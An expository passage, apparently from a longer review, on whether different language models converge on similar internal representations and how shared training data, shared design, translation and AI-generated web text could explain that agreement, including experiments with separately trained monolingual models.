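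On the same 204 pairings, the share of links that two models' trees have in common also grew with capability after calibration. The researchers then made both scores sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight,

w = exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ )

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, for 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and for almost nothing at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept nearly the same shares. A stricter test must give lower scores, so this decline proves little. The more informative result is that the growth with capability also flattened.

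*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes part of this. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the models' trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairings, but the paper did not establish a trend with model size. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence of convergence beyond nearest neighbours.

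The paper also questions the calibration by Gröger and colleagues. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold. These layers have the largest effective dimension, and they may not be the layers that produced the highest real score. If their chance level rises faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can remove or reverse a trend.

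This happened in some model families. A trend of 1 means the score always rises with model size, and −1 means it always falls. Calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA figures come from three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families.

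The evidence on debiased CKA, a version with an average chance score of zero, is mixed. Calibration changed its trend by 0.06 or less in *From Plato to Aristotle*, but lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01 in the earlier study by Gröger and colleagues. One possible reason is that Gröger and colleagues pooled three families of language models, while *From Plato to Aristotle* measured trends within each family.

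How the vectors are prepared also matters. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when the researchers clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. It is still unclear whether larger models converge in their overall arrangement of items, and even the trend in neighbour overlap can depend on choices like clipping.

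### Untrained models and shared design

Shuffling does not control for similarity that comes from the models' design. Two networks with random parameters will often each map similar inputs to similar vectors, so their similarity scores will be well above the shuffled baseline even though neither has learned anything.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed that similarity between the input images can distort CKA. They compared the first layers of image models on 20 photographs. CKA was 0.99 for two networks randomised by adding noise to every parameter, but 0.95 for a trained network and a further-trained version of it. They then subtracted from each model's table of similarities between the photographs the part predictable from the similarity of the raw images. After this correction, the trained networks scored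 higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.43 for the randomised ones. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that a trained network's first layer can have a CKA of nearly 1 with the same layer before training.

*Convergence Without Understanding* compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. It also compared untrained versions of 14 of the models. CKA averaged 0.864 among the untrained models and 0.612 among the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. Chance overlap would have been below 0.01, so unrelated vectors cannot explain these figures.

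The same designs produced a score higher than 0.612 with no learning, so the 0.612 alone does not show that the models had learned similar things. Subtracting one score from the other would not isolate the learned part, because training can destroy similarity that came from the design while creating similarity that comes from the data.

The CKA score also depended on the problems and the layers. It was 0.897 on problems that most of the models got wrong and 0.830 on those that most got right, which counts somewhat against the idea that models agree because they have understood how things are. In mathematics the order was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Agreement was much higher in the layers before a model's internal state began to indicate whether it would answer correctly (0.875) than in later layers (0.274).

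### Different seeds and ordinary variation

The seed baseline is the difference between two models trained identically except for the random seed. Only a difference larger than this needs another explanation. Suppose two models trained on different text have a CKA of 0.80. If two models trained on the same text from different seeds also score about 0.80, the change of text had no detectable effect. If they score 0.95, the change of text probably made the first two models less similar.

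The seed baseline can vary with the kind of word. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models trained with different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave to the next word or word fragment. The models quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was more reliable for frequent words and for function words, such as "the", than for rare words and content words. A study that compares rare words should therefore measure its seed baseline on rare words too.

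Networks trained from different seeds can also be used to test similarity scores. According to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, a good score should match each layer of one network with the same layer of the other. CKA did this well. Under an older score based on canonical correlations, the seventh layers of two such networks were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

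### Held-out items and overfitting

In the rotation fit, the researcher chooses Q to make the match as good as possible, so part of the match will be accidental when there are few items and long vectors. The risk is greater if the researcher allows any linear map instead of only rotations and reflections. A linear map between vectors with 1,000 entries has a million adjustable numbers and can usually fit 500 pairs of items perfectly, even if the pairing is random.

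The remedy is to fit the map on some items and score it on others. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits its maps on a set of training samples and describes a penalty on large map entries to limit overfitting when samples are few. *Filtered Inner Product Projection for Crosslingual Embedding Alignment* (2020) notes that earlier work on aligning languages kept the maps close to rotations, also to limit overfitting. If a map fitted on 400 words also aligns another 100, the two models share a relation that extends beyond the fitted pairs.

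### Patching and similarity that a model does not use

Two models may share a pattern that has no effect on either model's output. Activation patching tests for this by replacing part of a model's internal state, for example with one recorded on a different input, and checking whether the output changes as expected. Researchers can also patch states from one monolingual model into another if they have a suitable map between the two models' vectors.

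*Convergence Without Understanding* reports a related test, in which the researchers removed information instead of replacing it. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal states whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to a second model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on the 224 problems that at least ten had solved.

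The models seem to share some information about whether their answers are correct, but hardly use it. The evidence is weak because the classifier barely improved on guessing. The researchers also removed only information that a linear classifier could find, and a model might store the same information in another form. Still, a similarity score alone could not have shown that the information had so little effect.

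### Why the controls leave shared input in place

None of these controls rules out shared input as an explanation. For example, the two models trained on halves of the first country's writing about sheep both wrongly treat black as the usual colour.

- **Shuffled pairs:** scrambling the animals would lower the similarity score, so the agreement is not due to chance.
- **Untrained models:** they would have no particular link between "sheep" and "black", so the shared design does not explain it.
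- **Different seeds:** new models trained on the same text would learn the link again.
- **Held-out items:** a rotation fitted on other animals could still bring one model's "sheep" close to the other's.
- **Patching:** replacing the internal state that carries the link could change both models' answers about the colour of sheep.

Two models' agreement could pass all five tests even if the proportion they agree on is wrong. The controls show that the models learned something similar and use it, but cannot show whether it came from the world or from the text.

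*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors, agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement for a word was roughly proportional to one over the square root of its frequency, which is how the error of a statistical estimate usually depends on sample size. More text thus seems to give models a more precise estimate of something they share, but this could be a habit of writers rather than a fact about the world. To tell which, researchers have to change the training data, and they first need to know how much the models' training sets have in common.

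## Finding out what the training sets share, and what overlap does

Two training sets can share text at several levels, and removing one kind of sharing can leave the others in place.

| What the training sets share | Example |
|---|---|
| Identical documents | Both contain the same Wikipedia article about sheep |
| Common sources | Both draw on Wikipedia, but on different articles |
| A common language | One contains English newspapers, the other English forum posts |
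| Translated text | One contains an English article, the other its French translation |
| Text written by a model | Both contain pages written with the same chatbot |
| A common culture | One contains French reviews of a film, the other English reviews of it |

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to combine partial disclosures, studies of the web, and evidence from the models' output.

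### Identical documents and common sources

Many language models were trained on data from Common Crawl, a long-running project that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, note that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi, from five companies, were all trained on parts of Common Crawl. GPT, Llama and PaLM also had Wikipedia and collections of books in common.

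Training sets drawn from the same source need not contain the same documents. Common Crawl compares its monthly archives by dividing the number of distinct page contents found in both by the number found in either. In statistics that run to late 2024, this overlap is tiny, about the size of the 1% error in the estimates. Two developers who used different months might therefore share few exact copies. However, the comparison uses a digital fingerprint that changes if the page changes at all, so it misses near-copies. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe a public collection of web text in almost 200 languages. For most languages, they removed near-copies across all the crawls they used, instead of only within each crawl. The average share of unique text segments rose to 73%, from 52% in the previous version.

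Separate collections can also become alike because developers filter them the same way. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, selects web pages that look educational. In a conference report, Common Crawl (2026) describes a test in which rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the classifier's decision on about 7% of them. Two developers who apply this filter to different pages will both get more text that reads like Wikipedia.

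If the developers of both models publish their training data, as the OLMo and LLM-jp developers do, a researcher can count the shared documents directly. Otherwise, the researcher can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether its training data included a particular document. But these guesses are more accurate for some kinds of text than for others, so adding them up gives a biased estimate of what the whole training set contains.

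Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimate the mix of sources from text that the model generates. They first train a classifier to recognise each type of source and measure how often it confuses one type with another. Let C(i, j) be the average probability that the classifier assigns to source j when the text really comes from source i, and let p(j) be the average probability it assigns to source j across the model's output. The method then looks for the shares π(i) that best satisfy

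p(j) = Σ π(i) C(i, j)

where the sum runs over all sources i. For example, suppose the classifier labels 90% of real Wikipedia text as Wikipedia, but also 20% of other text. If it labels 34% of a model's output as Wikipedia, the true share w satisfies 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.34, so w is 20%.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight models with documented training mixes. With six broad types of source, the estimated and documented shares overlapped by 79% to 95%, compared with 40% to 48% for the best results from adding up membership guesses. The method's overlap fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 types, and to 30% with 87 programming languages. An outsider can therefore learn roughly how much web text, code or encyclopedia text went into a model, if the list of possible sources is right. The method can't show whether two models learned from the same pages.

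### How much of the text is English

In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) identified the language of 100,000 long documents from Common Crawl and found that 43.0% were in English. The web may be less English than that, since Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". According to Takase and Honda's figures, many models' training sets contain a much larger share of English than the crawl does.

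| | English | Largest other language | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% | Sample of documents |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% | None above 0.2% | Developer's disclosure |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% | Estimate |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% | Estimate |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% | Estimate |
| LLM-jp-3 (2024) | 63.4% | Japanese, 36.4% | Estimate |

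Takase and Honda estimated the language mix of each model's training data by having the model write 100,000 texts, prompted only with the marker that opens a document, and identifying the language of each text. They checked the method on Llama 2, whose developer disclosed its language mix. The rank correlation between the estimated and disclosed mixes was 0.77 for one size of the model and 0.80 for another, where 1 would mean the languages came in the same order. For three models with public corpora, it was between 0.61 and 0.71.

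These checks support the order of the languages better than the exact percentages. For Llama 3.1, the percentage also has some outside support. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, put the model's multilingual training text at about 8%, and the estimate leaves 7.7% for languages other than English. The method is less reliable for models trained further after the main run. For such versions of Llama 2, the rank correlation fell to about 0.6. This is a problem for auditing commercial chatbots, because outsiders can usually access only the final version.

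The estimates show that a model's country of origin can be a misleading guide to the languages in its training data. Qwen 3 comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, but its training data appear to contain about three times as much English as Chinese. Any agreement between Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3 is therefore between two models trained mostly on English.

Some developers have used less English. According to *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), English made up less than half of the training data for BLOOM, which covers 46 languages, and YAYI 2 had nearly equal amounts of English and Chinese. By contrast, *MEXA* (2024) reports that GPT-3's training data was more than 92% English. Trinley and colleagues describe Aya-23's training data as balanced between languages, but its developer has not released the data, so outsiders can't check. For public corpora, Oepen and colleagues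 calculate that English makes up 38% of the tokens (words or word fragments) in MADLAD-400, 55% in HPLT 3.0 and 78% in FineWeb.

All these percentages depend on language-identification software, which often fails on real web text. Common Crawl reports that in a test on 109 language varieties, the best of eight programs scored only 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed texts. English is probably much less affected than small languages with close relatives. When fluent speakers read samples from HPLT 3.0, an estimated 66% to 75% of the texts labelled Bosnian turned out to be in another language, usually Serbian, compared with at most 1% of those labelled English.

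### Translated text

Models trained on different languages can still learn the same content if one language's text is a translation of the other's. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched web crawls from 2017 to 2020 for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. They found at least one translation for 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of French ones. Of the 6.4 billion sentences in their collection of translations, 57.1% belonged to groups that covered three or more languages. They give no figure for how much of the whole web is machine-translated.

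Much of this text was probably machine-translated, since the translations were worse when a sentence existed in more languages. "Conversation and opinion" accounted for 40% of English sentences with versions in eight or more languages, but only 22.5% of those with versions in two. In a sample of the widely translated sentences that the researchers looked up, most came from low-effort English articles on topics such as how to be taken more seriously at work.

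Languages with little text are the most exposed to this overlap. In the source data, translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. A researcher might choose two small languages because they seem far from English and from each other, but much of the text in both may have been translated from the same English pages.

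Religious translation has a similar effect. In up to 25 of the HPLT 3.0 language collections, many of them for African languages, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. Two models trained on different collections of this kind would both have learned largely from the Bible, even though their training sets had no sentences in common. Oepen and colleagues also produced new training text for under-represented languages by machine-translating English documents, which adds to the shared content.

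If a developer has not released its corpus, a researcher can look for translations in public crawls of the same languages and period. Thompson and colleagues matched sentences by their vectors in a multilingual model. But that model scored machine translations as closer to the original than human translations, so the search may favour machine-translated text.

### Text written by other models

AI-generated text is a newer kind of common input. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl archives made between 2019 and August 2026. They used two AI detectors and corrected for their estimated error rates. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points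 a year after that.

The share of words that AI wrote could be much lower than the share of pages, since the count includes pages that people wrote and AI only edited. The share of pages is higher in English than in other languages, and ranges from 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links to 27.5% on the least central. A developer who favours well-known sites would therefore probably collect less AI-written or AI-edited text.

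One simple check is when the training data was collected. Two models trained on crawls from 2026 may both have learned from text written by the same earlier chatbots, even if their training sets have no page in common. This is very unlikely if the crawls are from before 2022.

Developers can also train one model on another's output, which is called distillation. Li and colleagues mention it as a way to make models similar on purpose, and cite the 2025 report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. A student model can pick up its teacher's traits without seeing any of the teacher's training documents, so a search for shared documents would not reveal the connection. An auditor also can't infer distillation from the similarity of two models alone, because that similarity is what the audit is meant to explain, so disclosure by the developer is better evidence.

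### Common culture

Culture is the hardest level to audit because no program can label a document with one culture as it can with one language. Country domains in web addresses give a rough indication. Oepen and colleagues found that the most frequent national domain in a language's collection usually belonged to a country where people speak the language. For a language spoken in several countries, the domains also suggest how much text comes from each. Web text in different languages also overlaps in genre. News reports were the most common type of text in many languages, and in the larger European languages descriptions of things for sale were often at least as common.

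Takase and Honda provide indirect evidence that cultural knowledge depends on the language of the training text. They compared models with different amounts of Japanese training. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge questions translated into Japanese rose with total computation, whatever the language. A shared English corpus might therefore affect how models represent cultural concepts such as festivals more than how they represent numbers.

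The test items researchers use to compare models can also reflect a particular culture. Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and Takase and Honda point out that a widely used test of general knowledge includes questions on US history and US law. Two models could look alike on such items partly because the items come from the culture best represented in both models' training data.

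### An experiment on shared documents

An audit shows what training data two models share but not how much the shared data affects their representations. To test this effect, Li and colleagues built pairs of equal-sized training sets and varied the proportion of items, from 0 to 1, that appeared in both. For photographs, they kept this proportion the same in every class, such as *dog* or *ship*. For text, they divided a corpus into 80 blocks and assigned the blocks at random.

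The models were image classifiers with a design called ResNet-18, a small image model that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, and nanoGPT, a small language model. At each level of overlap, Li and colleagues trained ten pairs of image models or six pairs of language models with different random seeds. They then fitted a straight line to the CKA scores:

| Training data | CKA at zero overlap | CKA at full overlap | Variation explained by the line |
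|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.45 | 0.57 | 98% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.49 | 0.61 | 98% |
| Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 | 53% |

These scores are for test items of the same kind as the training data. On Wikipedia text, which the Shakespeare models were not trained on, the fitted line rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but it explained only 19% of the variation because the scores were so scattered. The image-compression models scored about 0.99 at every level of overlap, so their scores had almost no room to rise.

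Sharing training data makes models more alike, but most of the similarity is present without it. With no training data in common, the CIFAR-100 models had about four fifths of their similarity score at full overlap, and the Shakespeare models had about nine tenths. Chance is unlikely to explain much of this similarity, because debiased CKA gave nearly the same range of scores. But Li and colleagues did not report scores for untrained models, so some of the similarity at zero overlap could come from the models' shared design.

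The result gives some support to claims of universal representations, because it counts against the idea that models agree mainly because they have memorised the same pages. The effect of identical documents may be even smaller in a web-sized corpus, where any one document matters less. But the experiment tests only the narrowest form of the shared-input explanation, since two random halves of Shakespeare still have the same author, language, period and stock of subjects. The two halves of the first country's writing about sheep similarly produce the same mistake without sharing a document.

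### Shared sources and shared tasks

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied how many whole corpora two language models shared. The corpora included children's stories, computer code and Shakespeare. On text from corpora that neither model had seen, the fitted CKA rose from 0.58 with no shared corpus to 1.00 when all were shared. This rise is six times as large as the rise from sharing more of Shakespeare.

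Li and colleagues call this "task overlap", but both language models were trained to predict the next word. The experiment varied the source of the text, so the result suggests that common sources can matter more than identical documents, although the number of shared documents also rose with the number of shared corpora. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to web-trained models, because stories and computer code differ far more than two months of Common Crawl do.

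The same approach gave less consistent results for images. When two CIFAR-100 classifiers shared more classes, their CKA on those classes fell, from 0.76 to 0.65 on the fitted line, but their CKA on unfamiliar pictures rose. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the greater variety of classes the models had to handle.

To separate the task from the data, they made a set of images that each showed a coloured shape and a digit. Both models in a pair trained on the same images, and only the labels could differ. At the lowest level of task overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit, and the fitted CKA was 0.01. At the middle level, each model learned two attributes, one of which they shared, and the fitted CKA was 0.33. At the highest level, both learned shape, digit and colour, and the fitted CKA was 0.65.

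The models therefore did not agree when they had to learn different things, even with identical images and an identical design. This supports the part of the shared-design explanation that concerns training objectives. But the labels also became more detailed, going from 8 shapes or 10 digits to 800 combinations. Detailed labels may have made each model keep more information about every image, which could raise the similarity by itself. Comparing two models that both learned only the shape would have helped separate the effect of a shared objective from the effect of detailed labels. The distinction between data and objective is also less clear for language models, since the text supplies both what a model reads and what it has to predict.

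Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.36 for shared data, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 for the experiments in which both increased together. These numbers are weak grounds for ranking the causes, because they come from different datasets and measure how predictably similarity changed with overlap, not how much it changed.

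Li and colleagues used only small models, so they draw no conclusions about commercial ones. They compared each model only with another of the same architecture, so their experiments cannot show how much shared data would matter between models of different architectures. They also did not vary the language of the training text. Testing its effect would require models trained on separate languages.

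## Comparing models trained on separate languages

A researcher can remove most of the text that two models share by training them on different languages, such as one only on French and the other only on Chinese. Each model has its own parameters and vocabulary. The researcher gives the first model a set of French sentences, gives the second their Chinese translations, and tests whether the two models' representations of the sentences are arranged similarly. Training the models on different parts of Shakespeare would also avoid shared documents, but the models would still share a language.

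### Word vectors and early language models

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever of Google trained word vectors separately on text in different languages. They used a list of known translations to fit a linear map from one language's vectors to another's. The map could then translate words that were not on the list, which suggests that the two sets of vectors were arranged similarly.

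Other researchers tried to find such maps without any known translations, by matching the overall shapes of the two sets. This worked for similar languages such as English and Spanish. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) found that it worked much less well for some languages with many word forms. It also worked much less well when the two corpora covered different kinds of text or when different algorithms had produced the vectors. For distant pairs such as English and Japanese, accuracy could be 0%.

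Those failures do not show that distant languages lack a common arrangement. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, traced the zeros to the method's first guess, which was too poor for the later steps to improve. Also in 2020, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard attributed most of the variation between language pairs to the amount of text and the length of training. The effect of different kinds of text is more relevant to the shared-input explanation, since it suggests vectors match partly because people in both languages write about the same things.

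*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), by Alexis Conneau and colleagues, extended the comparison to BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. The researchers trained a separate BERT model on each language and compared the English model with the French, German, Russian and Chinese models on translated sentences. CKA was only slightly lower between two monolingual models than between the two languages of a bilingual model, and it was lowest for untrained models. Most of the similarity therefore did not depend on training one model on both languages.

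### Thirty-six pairs of languages

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of this kind. It uses the models from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which were trained separately for 350 languages. The main comparison covers all 36 pairs of nine of these languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish.

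The nine models have the same design and 125 million parameters each, which is tiny by current standards. Chang and colleagues trained each model for ten passes over the equivalent of one gigabyte of English text, or about 200 million tokens. They adjusted the size of each corpus because some languages need more bytes for the same content. Khmer needs almost four times as many as English.

Zhou and colleagues represented each sentence as an average of the model's internal states over the sentence's tokens, giving later tokens more weight because the model has read more of the sentence by then. The table shows the average CKA at the last layer. FLORES and BOUQuET are collections of translated sentences.

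| Models and test items | CKA | CKA after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, FLORES sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Goldfish, BOUQuET sentences | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Goldfish, individual words in FLORES | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models, FLORES sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

All 36 pairs scored above the shuffled baseline at every layer. Their scores rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while the baseline stayed low. In another test, English paired with Amharic, Swahili, Tagalog or Uzbek scored 0.39 to 0.58 above the baseline.

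Zhou and colleagues argue that neither shared architecture nor surface statistics can explain the gap between matched and shuffled sentences, because shuffling leaves both unchanged. This claim is too strong, because untrained models can also score well above a shuffled baseline. In this comparison, untrained models might match a sentence with its translation by length or by digits such as 2007. An untrained baseline, like the one for the BERT models, would show how much of the gap comes from such clues.

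The five larger models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and come from different research groups. They are Pythia (English), Zh-Pythia (Chinese), Tucano (Portuguese), Bielik (Polish) and Minerva (Italian). All ten pairs scored well above the baseline, from 0.61 for Chinese and Polish to 0.84 for English and Portuguese. The Goldfish result is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of that family.

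However, two of the five models are probably not monolingual. Minerva's developers report that about half of its training text was English. Bielik appears to be adapted from Qwen2.5, a multilingual model with the same architecture. The three pairs that include neither model average 0.74, against 0.18 after shuffling, so the result does not depend on these two models.

### Why some languages agree more than others

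Models trained on related languages were more similar. CKA was 0.82 for English and German and 0.81 for English and French, but 0.65 for Chinese and Hindi and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, the rank correlation between CKA and the distance between the languages' grammars was −0.64, so models tended to be less similar when their languages' grammars differed more. CKA correlated less strongly with geographical distance (−0.44) and with the models' average prediction error (−0.43).

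Something connected with the languages or their speakers must contribute to agreement, in addition to the world they all describe. Otherwise, Chinese and Arabic models should agree as much as English and German models of the same quality. Grammar could contribute directly, since a model's internal state represents the form of a sentence as well as its meaning. But languages with similar grammars often have speakers who live near each other, translate each other's books and follow the same news. Zhou and colleagues note that their measures of distance are correlated, and they do not try to separate them.

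The 36 pairs are also not independent, because each language appears in eight of them. If the Arabic model were poor for some unrelated reason, all eight of its scores would fall. This is a version of Galton's problem, and it makes the correlations less certain than their reported significance suggests. The agreement between distant languages is easier to interpret, because shared grammar or close contact between the speakers probably explains less of it. Even the Chinese and Arabic models scored far above the baseline.

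### Rotating one model's sentences onto another's

CKA measures how similar two arrangements are but does not provide a way to map one onto the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore fitted a rotation for each pair of languages on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. They rotated each test sentence's vector from the first model and looked for the closest vector in the second. The closest vector belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

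More flexible maps, which could also stretch the vectors or bend the space, found the right translation only about 81% of the time. Their predictions were closer to the correct vectors on average, but the stretching changed the angles that determine which sentence is closest. Researchers working on word vectors had also found that rotations usually worked better than unrestricted linear maps.

A search can find the right translation even if the two models don't place it at exactly the same point. In a middle layer, where the search worked best, the error left after rotation was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. That corresponds to a rotation fit of only about 0.07 to 0.21. Most of the error lay in directions in which the target model's vectors vary little. The monolingual models thus match much better in which sentences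 are close together than in exact positions. The same pattern survives best in comparisons of language models with image models.

### Moving a fact from one model to another

Zhou and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a model trained on one language could use an internal state from a model trained on another. Suppose the English model is given "The capital of France is" and the German model is given the German for "The capital of Italy is". They record the English model's internal state at "France", rotate it, and substitute it for the German model's state at "Italy". They do this at every layer from a chosen layer to the last. They count the patch as successful if the German model then gives a higher probability to "Paris".

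For German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, the rotated English states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. The target model's own states succeeded in 76% to 98%. Random vectors with the same overall statistics succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English states did worse. The researchers fitted the rotations on whole sentences and did not adjust them for the new task, so the results are good evidence that the models share something they use.

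The measure is lenient, though, because it counts any rise in the probability of "Paris", even if the German model still gives "Rome" a higher probability. The paper nevertheless describes the model's prediction as flipping to the English model's answer. This leniency was a problem with the more flexible linear map, which raised the probability of both capitals, often raising the original answer more, so the researchers left it out of their main results. They also chose the best starting layer for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the German success rate was 79.7% instead of 85%.

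The same rotation worked for other kinds of fact between English and German, but less consistently. It raised the probability of a book's or play's author in 47% of cases, compared with 17% for random vectors and 55% for the German model's own states. For composers, the rotated states succeeded in 79% of cases and random vectors in 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The success rate of random vectors varied from 5% to 64% between types of fact, so the right baseline for each type is its own random rate rather than 50%.

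Any explanation of agreement between models can account for agreement on capitals. Books in nearly every culture name the same capital for France, often because they take it from similar reference works. A successful patch shows that both models link the country to its capital in compatible ways, but the link could reflect either the political fact itself or the encyclopaedias that repeat it.

### One story in three languages

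*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared three BERT models, one each trained on English, French and Chinese, with one another and with human listeners. The researchers used about 1,650 sentences from *The Little Prince* in each language. They fitted rotations from one model's vectors to another's on half of the sentences and tested them on the rest. On average, the correlation between rotated and actual vectors was 0.115 higher than for untrained models. The advantage was largest, at 0.154, in the later middle layers. English and French were generally the most similar pair.

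The brain scans came from 49 English, 35 Chinese and 29 French speakers, who had listened to the story in their own language. Zada and colleagues learned to predict each listener's brain activity from the BERT model for the listener's language. They then compared the predictions with the activity of people who had heard the same sentences in another language. Predictions were slightly less accurate across languages, particularly in areas that process sound, but they worked in much the same regions.

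The models therefore represent something that speakers of all three languages respond to, probably the content of the story. This is a useful addition to comparisons between models, because human brains do not share a model's architecture or training method. But the listeners also had a shared input, the same story, so their similar responses cannot show that English, French and Chinese speakers have the same concepts independently of it.

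### What the training texts still share

Separate languages remove some of the ways in which training sets can overlap and leave others in place. For the nine main Goldfish models, the position is roughly this:

| What the training sets share | Does the design remove it? |
|---|---|
| Identical documents | Yes, apart from stray foreign text |
| A common language | Yes, apart from stray foreign text |
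| Common sources | No |
| Translated text | No |
| Text written by chatbots | Probably, because most of the text is too old |
| A common culture | Only partly |

Most of the text for these languages probably comes from a single web collection released in September 2021. *Goldfish* builds on a corpus described in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), which took up to 32 million lines per language from that collection. All nine corpora are therefore likely to contain news of the same pandemic, elections and football tournaments. They may also contain many translations, which Thompson and colleagues found to be common in web crawls.

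The Goldfish corpora for languages with little web text draw more on Wikipedia, Bible translations and text that researchers had collected because it came with translations. This weakens the evidence from languages such as Amharic and Swahili, which otherwise seem like good choices because they are so different from English.

#### Where the test sentences come from

The test sentences may also make models look more alike. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, took all 3,001 of their sentences from English websites, in equal parts from Wikinews, the children's books on Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Professional translators produced the other versions. A Chinese sentence and its Arabic counterpart are therefore both translated from the same English sentence, and translations can follow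 the original's structure more closely than native writing would. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect its effect to be small when testing translation systems for languages with little text.

For *BOUQuET*, Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers write equal numbers of sentences in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and then translate them into English. The collection now has eight source languages and covers 275 languages in total (*Omnilingual MT*, 2026). The Goldfish models scored 0.76 on BOUQuET, almost the same as on FLORES, so the English origin of the FLORES sentences probably explains little of the average agreement.

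Arabic may be an exception. In the tables for individual pairs, its scores with the other eight languages ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 on FLORES but from 0.54 to 0.60 on BOUQuET. The cause is unclear, and the drop could reflect the quality or style of the Arabic versions instead of their origin.

Tests that use translated sentences favour content that both languages can express easily, because a translator has judged each pair equivalent. This holds whichever language the sentences were originally written in. Concepts on which the languages differ would need a separate test.

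### Stray text in other languages

A corpus meant to be in one language usually contains some text in others. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that six widely used English corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages, though this was often less than 1% of the text. Some lines contained a foreign phrase next to its English translation, which could teach a model how the two languages correspond.

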